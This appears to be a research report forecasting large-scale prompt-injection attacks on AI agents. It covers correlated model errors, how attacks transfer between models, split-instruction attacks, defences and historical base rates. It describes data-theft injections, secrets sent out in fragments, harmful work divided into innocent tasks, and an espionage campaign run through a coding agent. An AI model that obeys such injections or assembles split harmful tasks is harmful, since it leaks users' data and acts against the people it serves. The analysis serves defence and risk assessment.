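*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

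They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure is

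κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with accuracy when they compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers.

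A more recent paper, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), challenges both results on the grounds that models may err together simply because some questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly correcting his own earlier work.

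But correcting for difficulty can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues compared only OpenAI's models, the models' shared mistakes made the questions look difficult, and the similarity vanished. It came back as they added models from other developers. They could not tell whether difficulty or real similarity explained the shared mistakes in the Helm data. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

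Models may fail together because they were trained similarly or because some injections are hard for every model to resist. The dispute over the cause matters less than it seems for the size of an attack, since the attacker benefits from the total correlation either way. The cause matters more to a defender, because training models differently will not help much against an injection that is hard for all of them.

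Some of the reported correlations are also inflated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions, and contrasted it with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

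*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models' errors are correlated. Small open models chose between a true and a false answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Much of the similarity came from preference optimisation, a stage of training that pushes a model towards the answers people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80.

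*N* agents with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent agents. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and adding more copies can never raise that number above 1/0.68, or about 1.5. With a correlation of 0.40, the limit is 2.5. These correlations were measured on questions about popular misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they usually are.

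### One injection, many models

Two models that give the same wrong answer won't necessarily obey the same injection. The best evidence on injections comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the results. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

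The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% of the time on other weak models. An attacker who beats the strongest model can therefore probably beat many other models, whereas practising on a weak model mostly helps against other weak ones.

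A single template, with small changes to its wording, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. However, participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for the others, so the attacks may transfer better than independently written ones would. Participants could also see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, information that real attackers usually lack. The models date from 2025, and most ran without step-by-step reasoning.

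Even copies of one model did not always fail together. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same model, the attacks sometimes failed, though on the Claude and GPT models they worked at least half the time. If 0.5% of all attempts succeed against Opus 4.5 and 50% of those succeed again when rerun, the correlation between copies is roughly (0.50 − 0.005)/0.995, or about 0.5. An attacker who sent 1,000 copies an injection that had already worked in a private test would then compromise about 500 of them, compared with the average of 20 in the worked example.

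A single correlation poorly describes a population of agents that mixes strong and weak models. Even if every attack that beat Opus 4.5 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between their failures could not exceed 0.23, because Gemini fails so much more often. Forecasters should instead use the share of agents running each model and the rate at which attacks transfer between models.

Other tests agree that transfer depends on which models are involved:

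- *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) took web pages that reliably compromised one small open model and tried them on two others, from Google and Meta. They compromised both more than 80% of the time, whatever the defence.
- Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that injections developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5.
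- *NameTrap* (2026) tested misleading text in code on ten models. The text caused at least one security flaw in 52% of the pairs of models when they ran inside the coding agent OpenCode, and in 73% inside Claude Code. In about a quarter of all pairs it worked better on the new model than on the one used to write it.

The results for small open models are probably weak evidence about attacks on the leading products, given what Hofer and colleagues found. Some evidence also suggests that models from the same developer share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, reports similar patterns of vulnerability between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Andy Zou, who also worked on the 2026 competition, says in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that 15–50% of attacks transfer between models.

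Attackers can also reuse the method instead of the text. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a model trained to attack one leading model also succeeded against six others it had not encountered in training. Attackers therefore need less work to attack each new model, but the result is weaker evidence that one message would compromise them all.

Whether two models give the same wrong answers is an unreliable guide to whether the same attacks work on both. Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike. But in the competition, a model's score on a hard science test barely predicted how often attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. Dziemian et al. think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. A developer can train a model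 to ignore instructions in web pages without changing which facts it gets wrong.

Shared wrong answers are more relevant to attacks that contain no instructions, such as a fabricated financial report or a false signal about a scarce good. These attacks work when agents believe something untrue, which is close to what the question-answering studies measure. But average agreement on a fixed set of questions may understate the danger, because an attacker can search for the falsehoods that most models accept.

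### Different agents, same page

All these experiments show each model the same text. They don't test whether real agents would read the same text, which can make agents fail together even if their models have nothing in common.

Suppose 1,000 agents rely on one page, and there is a 10% chance that an attacker has poisoned it. Each agent runs on a different model and, if the page is poisoned, has a 20% chance of obeying it, independently of the others. Each agent's overall chance of compromise is 2%, as before. But if one agent is compromised, the page must be poisoned, so each other agent's chance rises to 20%. The correlation between any two agents' compromises is (0.20 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.18, and it comes entirely from the shared page.

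Several of the systemic traps that Franklin and colleagues describe depend on agents sharing a source, and in some of them no agent makes a mistake in the usual sense. If a trusted index shows a shortage, buying early is sensible, and a better model might buy even sooner. Agents could protect themselves by checking a second source, as long as it doesn't copy the first.

### What makes agents fail less alike

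Companies can make agents' errors less correlated without using different models. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Mixing two model families did slightly better, lowering the correlation to 0.40. Varying how much randomness was added to each copy's answers lowered it to 0.45, but accuracy fell by 4.4%.

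Giving agents different instructions may help less against injections. Hofer and colleagues built injections that worked on tasks they weren't designed for, so agents with different jobs won't necessarily react differently to the same injection.

Giving agents different tools probably helps more. The 2026 competition included agents with ordinary software tools, coding agents, and agents that operate a screen, and only one tactic was among the top three in more than one of these settings. An agent's tools and permissions also limit the damage an attack can do, since an agent without access to a bank account can't take money from it.

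Agents' timing is easy to vary. If 1,000 agents check a page at nine o'clock each morning and an attacker poisons it just before, all of them read the poisoned version. If they check at random times over the day and the owner repairs the page after two hours, only about 83 read the poisoned version. But agents that compete on speed, such as trading agents, can't delay their checks, and they are among the most likely to set off a cascade.

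Human approval can, in principle, reduce the risk the most. Suppose that in the original example, with a correlation of 0.3, each user independently rejects 90% of the harmful actions an agent proposes. The expected number of compromised agents falls from 20 to 2, and the correlation falls to about 0.03 because the users' separate decisions add independent randomness. The probability that more than 100 agents are compromised falls from 6% to below 0.01%.

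Real users are unlikely to be so careful or so independent. A message that makes a payment look routine will fool many of them, and people who approve fifty actions a day may stop reading the requests. Many agents also rarely or never ask for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found four browser agents that asked only at risky steps such as payments and logins. It also found six business platforms whose agents often run without human involvement once an event such as a new email triggers them.

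### The cost of a mixture

Running agents on a mix of models makes it less likely that they all fail at once, but it gives an attacker more chances to find a vulnerable model. Suppose an injection has a 2% chance of working on any given model and, if it works, compromises every agent running on that model. If 1,000 agents all run on one model, the chance of losing all of them is 2%. If they are split evenly among four models that fail independently, that chance falls below one in six million, but the chance of losing at least 250 agents rises from 2% to about 8%. The expected loss is 20 agents in both cases.

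Which is better depends on how much harm a single failure can do. A financial regulator worried about a market collapse should prefer the four models. A company whose agents all have access to the same customer records should worry more about the 8%, because one compromised agent may be enough to leak those records.

Many companies already have such a mixture, though they didn't choose it for security. In a panel of about 1,000 companies cited in a16z's *leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise ai arms race*, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both.

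The models in a mixture are also rarely equally strong. If 1,000 agents all failed at the rate of Opus 4.5 in the competition, an average attack would compromise five of them. Switching half of them to a model as weak as Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise that to 45. A company can avoid this by mixing only strong models from different developers. But the attacks that beat the strongest model in the competition also worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, so even a mixture of strong models protects much less against the best attacks than against average ones.

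## Whether attacks split into harmless-looking parts work in practice

AI agents sometimes assemble and obey an instruction that reaches them in pieces, at least in test environments. The clearest experiment dates from September 2026, about six months after Franklin and colleagues called such attacks "more hypothetical". Much of the other evidence people cite is about other kinds of attack, because researchers use "compositional" for three different kinds.

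### Three kinds of composition

Planted fragments are pieces of an instruction that an outsider leaves for someone else's agent to combine. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) gives the example of fragments scattered through résumés so that a screening agent rates the applicant highly whatever their qualifications.

A divided request comes from the agent's own user. Either the user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking tasks, or an agent system does so while planning the work.

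A multi-key backdoor is a hidden response that a model is trained to give only when several triggers occur together. Huang and colleagues (2024) and Tong and colleagues (2024), whom Franklin and colleagues cite, scattered the triggers across the parts of a prompt or the turns of a conversation. The models usually gave the hidden response when all the triggers were present and rarely gave it otherwise. This was an early sign that a model could react to a combination of harmless-looking parts, but the researchers had trained these models to do so.

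Success with one kind of attack is weak evidence that the others will work. An attacker who splits a request into smaller tasks gives each one directly to the model, so the attack doesn't depend on an agent finding planted text. A backdoor requires tampering with a model's training, which someone who can only post web pages or send email can't do. Planting fragments of an instruction doesn't require access to training, but the agent has to find every fragment, connect them and follow the resulting instruction.

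### Planted fragments

In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the September experiment on seven models, using agents that handled email, GitHub projects or Slack messages. They tested each model on 81 combinations of an ordinary task and a harmful goal, such as sending confidential data to an outsider. They split each harmful instruction into two pieces, placed them in long text that the agent would retrieve, and added a general request to combine them. After each failed attack, a language model revised the wording and tried again.

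Averaged across models, the split instructions succeeded in 61.4% of combinations, compared with 32.8% for whole instructions refined by the same kind of search. An older splitting method without search succeeded in 5.1%, so an attacker would probably have to practise on a copy of the target agent. The search could run the agent up to 129 times and stopped at the first success, so the 61.4% and 32.8% are higher than the chance that a single attempt would work.

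In their main tests, Lee and colleagues put both pieces in the same retrieved text. They also put them in the outputs of separate tools, which is closer to splitting an instruction between an email and a web page. The table shows how often each version succeeded.

| Model | Whole instruction | Split within one text | Split across tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
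| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

Splitting an instruction across tool outputs worked only modestly more often on average than using it whole, and on Qwen it worked less often. It never worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, perhaps because OpenAI had used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to injections. Doubling the surrounding text raised the average success rate to 47.6%, but the attack still never worked on Luna.

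The researchers also checked whether the attacks needed both pieces by taking successful attacks on four models and removing parts of them. The request to combine the pieces never worked by itself. With one piece left in place, the attack still succeeded up to 29.3% of the time, depending on the model and the environment, so some pieces contained enough of the attack to work without the other.

A bigger limitation is that Lee and colleagues put no filter between the sources and the agent. Attackers split instructions mainly to get past filters, but these results show only that many models resist split instructions less well than whole ones. A filter might also detect the request to combine the pieces, since ordinary emails seldom tell the reader to gather scattered pieces and act on them.

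Even so, the experiment moves planted fragments from step 1 to step 2 of the ladder for a single agent. OpenAI's Slack test, in which one message led an agent to further parts of an instruction, also supports this.

There is less evidence for the version that Franklin and colleagues describe, in which several cooperating agents pool what they have read. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a system with a manager and three sub-agents. The attacker controls four tools, each of which adds an encrypted piece of a program to its output. Although the title refers to backdoors, no model was trained to respond to a trigger. After the agents finish, separate software controlled by the attacker collects the pieces from the agents' memory and runs the program. The attack needs all four pieces, and it succeeded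 in 428 of the 981 runs in which the tools planted at least one.

The agents in this test carried the pieces without understanding them, so the result doesn't show that agents would combine fragments of an instruction and obey it. An attacker who controls the tools, as well as software that can read every agent's memory, has already broken into the system and may not need the agents. The cooperating-agents version is still at step 1 on this evidence.

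### Harmful work divided into innocent tasks

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied a user who has access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that often doesn't. In one test, the strong model wrote an ordinary program and the weak model then added a security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, both very old now, succeeded together on 43% of 300 tasks. Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama succeeded on about 3% of them at best.

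That pair showed the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded on 24% of the tasks alone and 50% with Opus. Splitting the task but giving both halves to the same model barely helped Llama and made Mistral do worse, so most of the gain came from combining a capable model with a compliant one.

In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which a user makes one routine-sounding request and the agent system's own planning model splits it into three tasks for sub-agents. For example, a user asks for customer account data to be available on board members' personal devices. The planner creates tasks to extract the data, reformat it and publish it to an outside service. Each task is routine, but together they break the company's rules on personal data. Ten of 14 such requests produced a plan that broke a policy.

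An employee who didn't know the rules could make the same request in good faith, so these cases cover accidents as much as attacks. The pipeline was also simulated, and Ahad and colleagues leave tests on live agent frameworks to future work.

According to the paper's abstract, every step passed six kinds of classifier, but one of them flagged 16 of the 42 steps. That classifier was of little practical use, since it also flagged 7 of 24 steps from harmless plans. More importantly, when Ahad and colleagues had a language model analyse the plans, it found a violation within a single step in all 14 scenarios. A better check on individual steps might therefore catch many of these plans.

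Attackers also split up their requests in a real espionage campaign. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The operators gave Claude small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told it that it was doing defensive security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

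Split requests have therefore reached step 5, but in this case nobody planted fragments for a victim's agent to find. The operators also lied about their purpose, so it is unclear how much the splitting contributed. This case should barely raise a forecaster's probability of a planted-fragment attack.

### The chance of assembling the parts

An attacker who plants fragments needs several things to go right. Suppose there are *n* pieces, the agent finds each with probability *f*, a filter lets each through with probability *q*, and the agent obeys the assembled instruction with probability *s*. If all of these are independent,

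chance of success = (*f* × *q*)ⁿ × *s*

With three pieces, *f* = 0.3, *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, the chance is (0.3 × 0.9)³ × 0.5, or about 1%. These values are illustrative, since none of the experiments measured *f* or *q* on a real product.

An instruction sent whole has to arrive only once. If the filter lets whole instructions through with probability *w*, and the other values stay the same, the attack succeeds with probability 0.3 × *w* × 0.5. This is higher than the split attack's 1% unless *w* is below about 6.6%.

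The filters that Paul and Nandy tested cut the success rate of injections in outside content from 43% to 9.5%, so they let through about 22% of the injections that would otherwise have worked. At that rate, a whole instruction succeeds about 3.3% of the time, roughly the same as one split in two (about 3.6%) and more than three times as often as one split in three. An attacker who prefers the simplest method that works would therefore have little reason to split instructions. This fits Unit 42's finding that splitting made up only 1.8% of the methods it saw for overcoming safeguards.

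However, the assumption that the agent finds each piece independently matters a great deal, and it may not hold. One search of an inbox might return all of an attacker's emails or none of them, and some agents read far more widely than others. The next table keeps the average chance of finding each piece at 0.3 and varies only how often the agent finds all three.

| How the agent finds the pieces | Finds all three | Attack succeeds | Splitting is better if *w* is below |
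|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than one | 0% | 0% | never better |
| Independently | 2.7% | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| Half of agents find each piece 50% of the time, half 10% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 15% |
| All or none | 30% | 10.9% | 73% |

The same attack's chance of success thus ranges from zero to 11%, although the agent is equally likely to find any given piece in every row. A filter's decisions may also be correlated, since one author wrote all the pieces. If the filter passes or blocks all three together, the chance in the last row rises to 13.5%.

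Fernandez Arias and colleagues' results suggest that agents differ greatly. One small Qwen model completed the attack in 84% of runs with one set of tools and in 19% with another. Across all models and tools, the rate ranged from 5% to 84%. Multiplying average probabilities would therefore probably underestimate how often an agent collects every piece.

Whole and split attacks may also differ in the final step. In Lee and colleagues' tests, instructions split across tool outputs succeeded about 1.24 times as often as whole ones. Applying that ratio here raises the 6.6% threshold only to about 8%, so this difference matters much less than whether the agent finds the pieces together.

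Splitting an instruction becomes more attractive to attackers as agents read more. If the chance of finding each piece rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the three-piece attack succeeds about 19% of the time even if the agent finds each piece independently, compared with about 9% for a whole instruction that passes the filter 22% of the time. So attackers could start splitting instructions because users have connected their agents to more sources, even if attack methods don't improve.

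### Defences that track earlier steps

A defender can stop the harm without recognising the assembled instruction. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system outside the model that records what an agent has done and forbids certain combinations of actions. For example, an agent might have permission to read confidential files and to send email outside the company, but not to do both in one session. This restriction applies whether the instruction came from one document or was split across three.

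This system blocked every attack in 544 data-theft cases from an existing benchmark. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from its list, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, so the defence depends heavily on someone listing the right combinations. It is also much weaker against harm that takes only one permitted action, and 60.4% of the direct-harm attacks in the same benchmark succeeded.

Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants to defeat the system, which blocked 23 of them. The other succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in another, because the system records combinations only within a single session. This is a serious gap for agents with long-term memory, which could read a file on Monday and email its contents on Friday. The 23 blocked attacks are also weaker evidence that the system works because the same person designed the attacks and the defence.

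The protection also blocks some legitimate work, because such work often combines the same actions as an attack. The share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve some of the blocked actions, and by 13.9 points without such approval.

Attackers can split stolen data as well as malicious input. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes an injection that makes an agent send a secret in four pieces, each in a separate request, so that a filter searching for the complete secret finds nothing. A rule that blocks all outside requests after the agent reads the secret would still stop the first piece.

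For divided requests, Ahad and colleagues propose having a language model check the whole plan before any sub-agent starts work. They report that this check, combined with rules that track where data goes, caught all ten successful attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. But a plan counted as a successful attack only if the language model had already judged it unsafe, so the check could not have missed one. The data-tracking rules, which were not part of that definition, caught nine of the ten and raised no false alarms. This is better evidence, though the test was very small.

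Watching a whole run doesn't always work much better than checking each tool output separately. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a whole-run detector that flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, typically twelve steps before the run ended. It raised false alarms on only 1.1% of runs that contained no attack fragments. But detectors that looked at one tool output at a time caught 94–100% of attacks, because encrypted text stands out in ordinary output.

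The researchers then rewrote the recorded fragments as ordinary words and stopped the detectors from using the length of the text. The detector that read the run so far caught 44% of attacks, compared with 30% for the one that read only a single output. Fragments of a plain-English instruction would probably be closer to this harder case. The detectors also transferred poorly: one trained on encrypted fragments in one set of tools caught almost no attacks in the other set.

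### Tests on real products

None of these studies planted fragments for an unmodified commercial agent with its usual connections and filters. Such a test could use a harmless goal, such as adding a particular word to a summary. Several measurements would be especially useful:

- How often an agent doing ordinary work reads two or more sources that the same outsider could have written. Vendors could estimate this from their logs without attacking anything.
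- How often whole and split versions of the same instruction succeed on the first attempt with the vendor's filters switched on. Testing each piece alone would show whether the agent really had to combine them.
- Whether an agent combines a piece it read in one session with another that it reads days later.
- Whether agents belonging to different people assemble an instruction when each has read only part of it.

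If a split instruction worked on a real product, planted fragments would reach step 3. That result should raise a forecast of real attacks more if the product's filters stopped the whole instruction but missed the split one, because attackers would then have a practical reason to start splitting. If both versions got through equally often, attackers could keep using the whole one.

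## Which past events can supply a base rate

Nobody has published a confirmed case of a systemic attack on AI agents, or a real case of an attack that split an instruction across separate sources, so forecasters have to get a base rate from other kinds of events. The usual method is reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster ignores the details of the case at first, finds similar past cases, and uses how often the outcome occurred in them as a starting estimate.

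Conversable Economist (2023) reprints part of an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains how he came to the idea. About 50 years earlier, Kahneman and colleagues were writing a school textbook. Each privately estimated how long it would take, and the answers all fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one of the group, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still given an optimistic estimate.

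*From Nobel Prize to project management* uses "inside view" for a judgment based on one's own plan, like the group's, and "outside view" for one based on comparable cases, like the expert's second answer. Miessler's six-step story about a prompt injection worm is an inside view, while a count of how often worms have caused large losses is an outside view.

Most of the evidence for the method comes from construction and similar projects. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 papers by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, found that the method generally improves cost estimates. In one study, though, it beat other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A narrower class has cases that are more similar to the new one, but it has fewer of them, so its average is less reliable. This is a serious problem for forecasting attacks on AI agents, since three of the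 four classes below have between two and 24 cases.

Kahneman's advice was to use several classes and to think harder if they disagree. These four disagree a lot.

### From public demonstration to real use

This class contains attack techniques that researchers have publicly shown to work and that someone else could gain from copying. The measured time ends when someone outside research first uses the technique for gain or harm (step 4 of the ladder), whether or not the attempt succeeds. The table shows four well-known techniques as of early December 2026.

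| Technique | Public demonstration | First known use for gain or harm | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency confusion | February 2021 | Within about a month | 0.1 |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | July 2025 at the latest | 2.4 |
| Spectre | January 2018 | None confirmed | 8.9 so far |
| Adversarial images | December 2013 | None confirmed | 13 so far |

Dependency confusion exploits the tools programmers use to fetch ready-made code packages by name. An outsider publishes a package with the same name as one of a company's private packages, and the company's tools fetch the outsider's version instead. Alex Birsan, a security researcher, got harmless code into more than 35 companies this way and earned over $130,000 in rewards. Within 48 hours of the news, Sonatype (2021), which sells protection against such packages, had flagged more than 275 imitations. PortSwigger's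 *Tactic gathers pace as malicious packages proliferate* reports more than 5,000 in less than a month.

Many of the people who copied the dependency confusion technique were seeking rewards of their own, according to Sonatype's *Dependency Confusion Attacks Are Not Going Away*, so it would be a mistake to count all 5,000 copycat packages as attacks. But Sonatype's *PyPI and npm Flooded With Over 5,000 Dependency Confusion Copycats* also describes packages that stole system files, so the technique did reach people with bad intentions within weeks.

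Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. The true lag between description and use is probably shorter than the 2.4 years between these dates, because hidden text can go unnoticed for a long time.

Spectre is a weakness in processors that lets one program infer another's secrets. Working attack code has been available for years, but there seems to be no confirmed case of anyone using it on a victim. An attacker who can already run code on someone's computer usually has easier ways to steal a password. Adversarial images contain small, computed changes that make a model misread them. Apruzzese and colleagues found no real attacker computing such changes, and no clear criminal case seems to have appeared since.

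These techniques had a combined waiting time of about 24 years and produced two uses, or roughly 0.08 uses per technique per year. The rate depends heavily on what counts as use. Since 2023 artists have used Glaze, a program that makes small changes to their pictures so that AI models can't easily copy their style. The AI researcher Mark Riedl hid a joke for Microsoft's Bing chatbot on a personal web page about a month after the paper by Greshake and colleagues. If both count, the rate doubles to about 0.16.

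The main source of error in this class is survivorship bias. People remember Spectre because it was famous and dependency confusion because others copied it, but they have forgotten many conference papers whose attacks nobody ever used. Adding ten forgotten techniques that each went five years without use would lower the rate from 0.08 to 0.03.

An average also obscures that attackers took weeks to use one technique and still haven't used two others. Dependency confusion was easy to copy and offered an immediate reward, whereas Spectre was difficult to use and offered little that simpler attacks didn't. A self-replicating injection or a split instruction is only text, so it would be easy to copy once somebody had a working version. But like Spectre, either offers most attackers little extra as long as plain injections work. Birsan had also broken into real companies before publishing anything,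 while split instructions have worked only in test environments, so the period to measure for them has arguably not started.

### Published software flaws

A much larger class is all software flaws with a CVE identifier, the standard catalogue number for a publicly known flaw. The base rate here is the share of these flaws that attackers ever exploit. The best-known data come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each flaw's chance of being exploited in the next 30 days. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a smaller list of flaws known to have been exploited.

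| Source of the count | Exploited | Published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS data, to May 2024 | 13,807 | 237,687 | 5.8% |
| Confirmed cases, 2018 to July 2026 | 3,769 | 253,912 | 1.5% |
| CISA's list, early December 2026 | 1,814 | About 350,000 | 0.5% |

The EPSS figures are from the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024). Root Evidence (2026), a security company, counted the confirmed cases, and the size of the US list is from 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. The 350,000 is an estimate, the sum of the 318,000 flaws that EPSS covered in June (Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*) and half of the roughly 66,000 forecast for 2026 (APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026).

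The highest share is more than ten times the lowest, largely because the sources count different things. EPSS draws on many organisations' records of exploitation activity. CISA accepts attempts as evidence too, but SC Magazine reports that it lists a flaw only if the flaw also has an identifier and a patch or workaround. Many prompt injections have neither, so a wave of attacks on agents might never appear on CISA's list. The EPSS data also has gaps, and the Cyentia Institute found that it was missing about a third of the flaws on CISA's list. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* points out more generally that "no observed activity" only means that nobody saw any.

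Even the 5.8% exploitation rate is a poor guide to mass attacks. Half of the exploited flaws never reached more than 0.02% of the organisations in the EPSS data, and only 4.5% reached more than one in ten. Multiplying 5.8% by 4.5% gives 0.26%, so about one published flaw in 380 was widely exploited. This is a better starting point than 5.8% for estimating the likelihood of systemic attacks, though 5.8% is more useful for estimating whether anyone will try a technique at all.

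The reference class is most misleading when forecasters have to decide what counts as one case. If all self-replicating injections are one technique, the starting chance that someone will ever use it is about 6%. But Truong-Le and colleagues list 18 multi-agent attacks. If each has a 6% chance of being used, independent of the others, the chance that attackers use at least one is 67%. If each instead has a 0.26% chance of widespread exploitation, the chance that at least one is widely exploited is about 5%. There is no single correct way to divide techniques into cases, so the forecaster should choose one before calculating the estimate.

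The timing of past software exploits is probably also a poor guide to attacks on agents. Among exploited flaws, 40% were first exploited within a month of publication and 70% within a year, while only 7% went three years or more. A forecast based on these figures would give self-replicating injections, which have gone almost three years without use since the first experiments in 2024, very little chance of being used in the future. But software flaws become less useful over time because people install patches, and an injection technique may become more useful as people connect more agents to their email.

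The share also depends on how fast people find new flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, reports that the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws was down to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. A fall in this ratio therefore doesn't show that attackers have become less active. Flaws that AI had helped to find were no more likely to be exploited than others, with attackers having exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%).

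KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to the US list of exploited flaws by 27 November, compared with 245 in all of 2025, and most of the increase came after July. This fits the NCSC's report of more AI-assisted attacks since September, though CISA may also have changed how quickly it adds flaws.

### Large cyber events

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists events since 1998 that cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and hit a significant number of victims. Large losses to a single victim don't count. For example, the $1.4 billion breach at the credit agency Equifax was costly enough but not broad enough, according to The Loop, a political science blog that carried an earlier version of the list.

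The list has 24 events over 28 years, with none in 2025, which gives a rate of about 0.86 a year. But the events come in clusters, so the choice of period can change the rate nearly tenfold.

| Period | Events | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | 2.0 |
| 2005–2025 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 2009–2022 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 2023–2024 | 4 | 2.0 |

*Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* (Johansmeyer, September 2024) reports four events in 16 months, or three a year. A count that starts just before a cluster and stops just after it will always produce a high rate. The four events together cost $5.7 billion, less than a tenth of the estimate for the worst single event on the later list.

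The loss estimates are weak. Johansmeyer collected 93, many from popular articles that may have copied one another, and admits that choosing among them took a lot of judgement. The FBI put the damage from the 1999 Melissa virus at $80 million, which is too low for the list. Johansmeyer treats that figure as an outlier and uses $1.3 billion, before adjusting for inflation. If every estimate were three times too high, nine events would fall below the threshold and the rate would be 0.54 a year. Even an error that large would change the rate less than the choice of period does.

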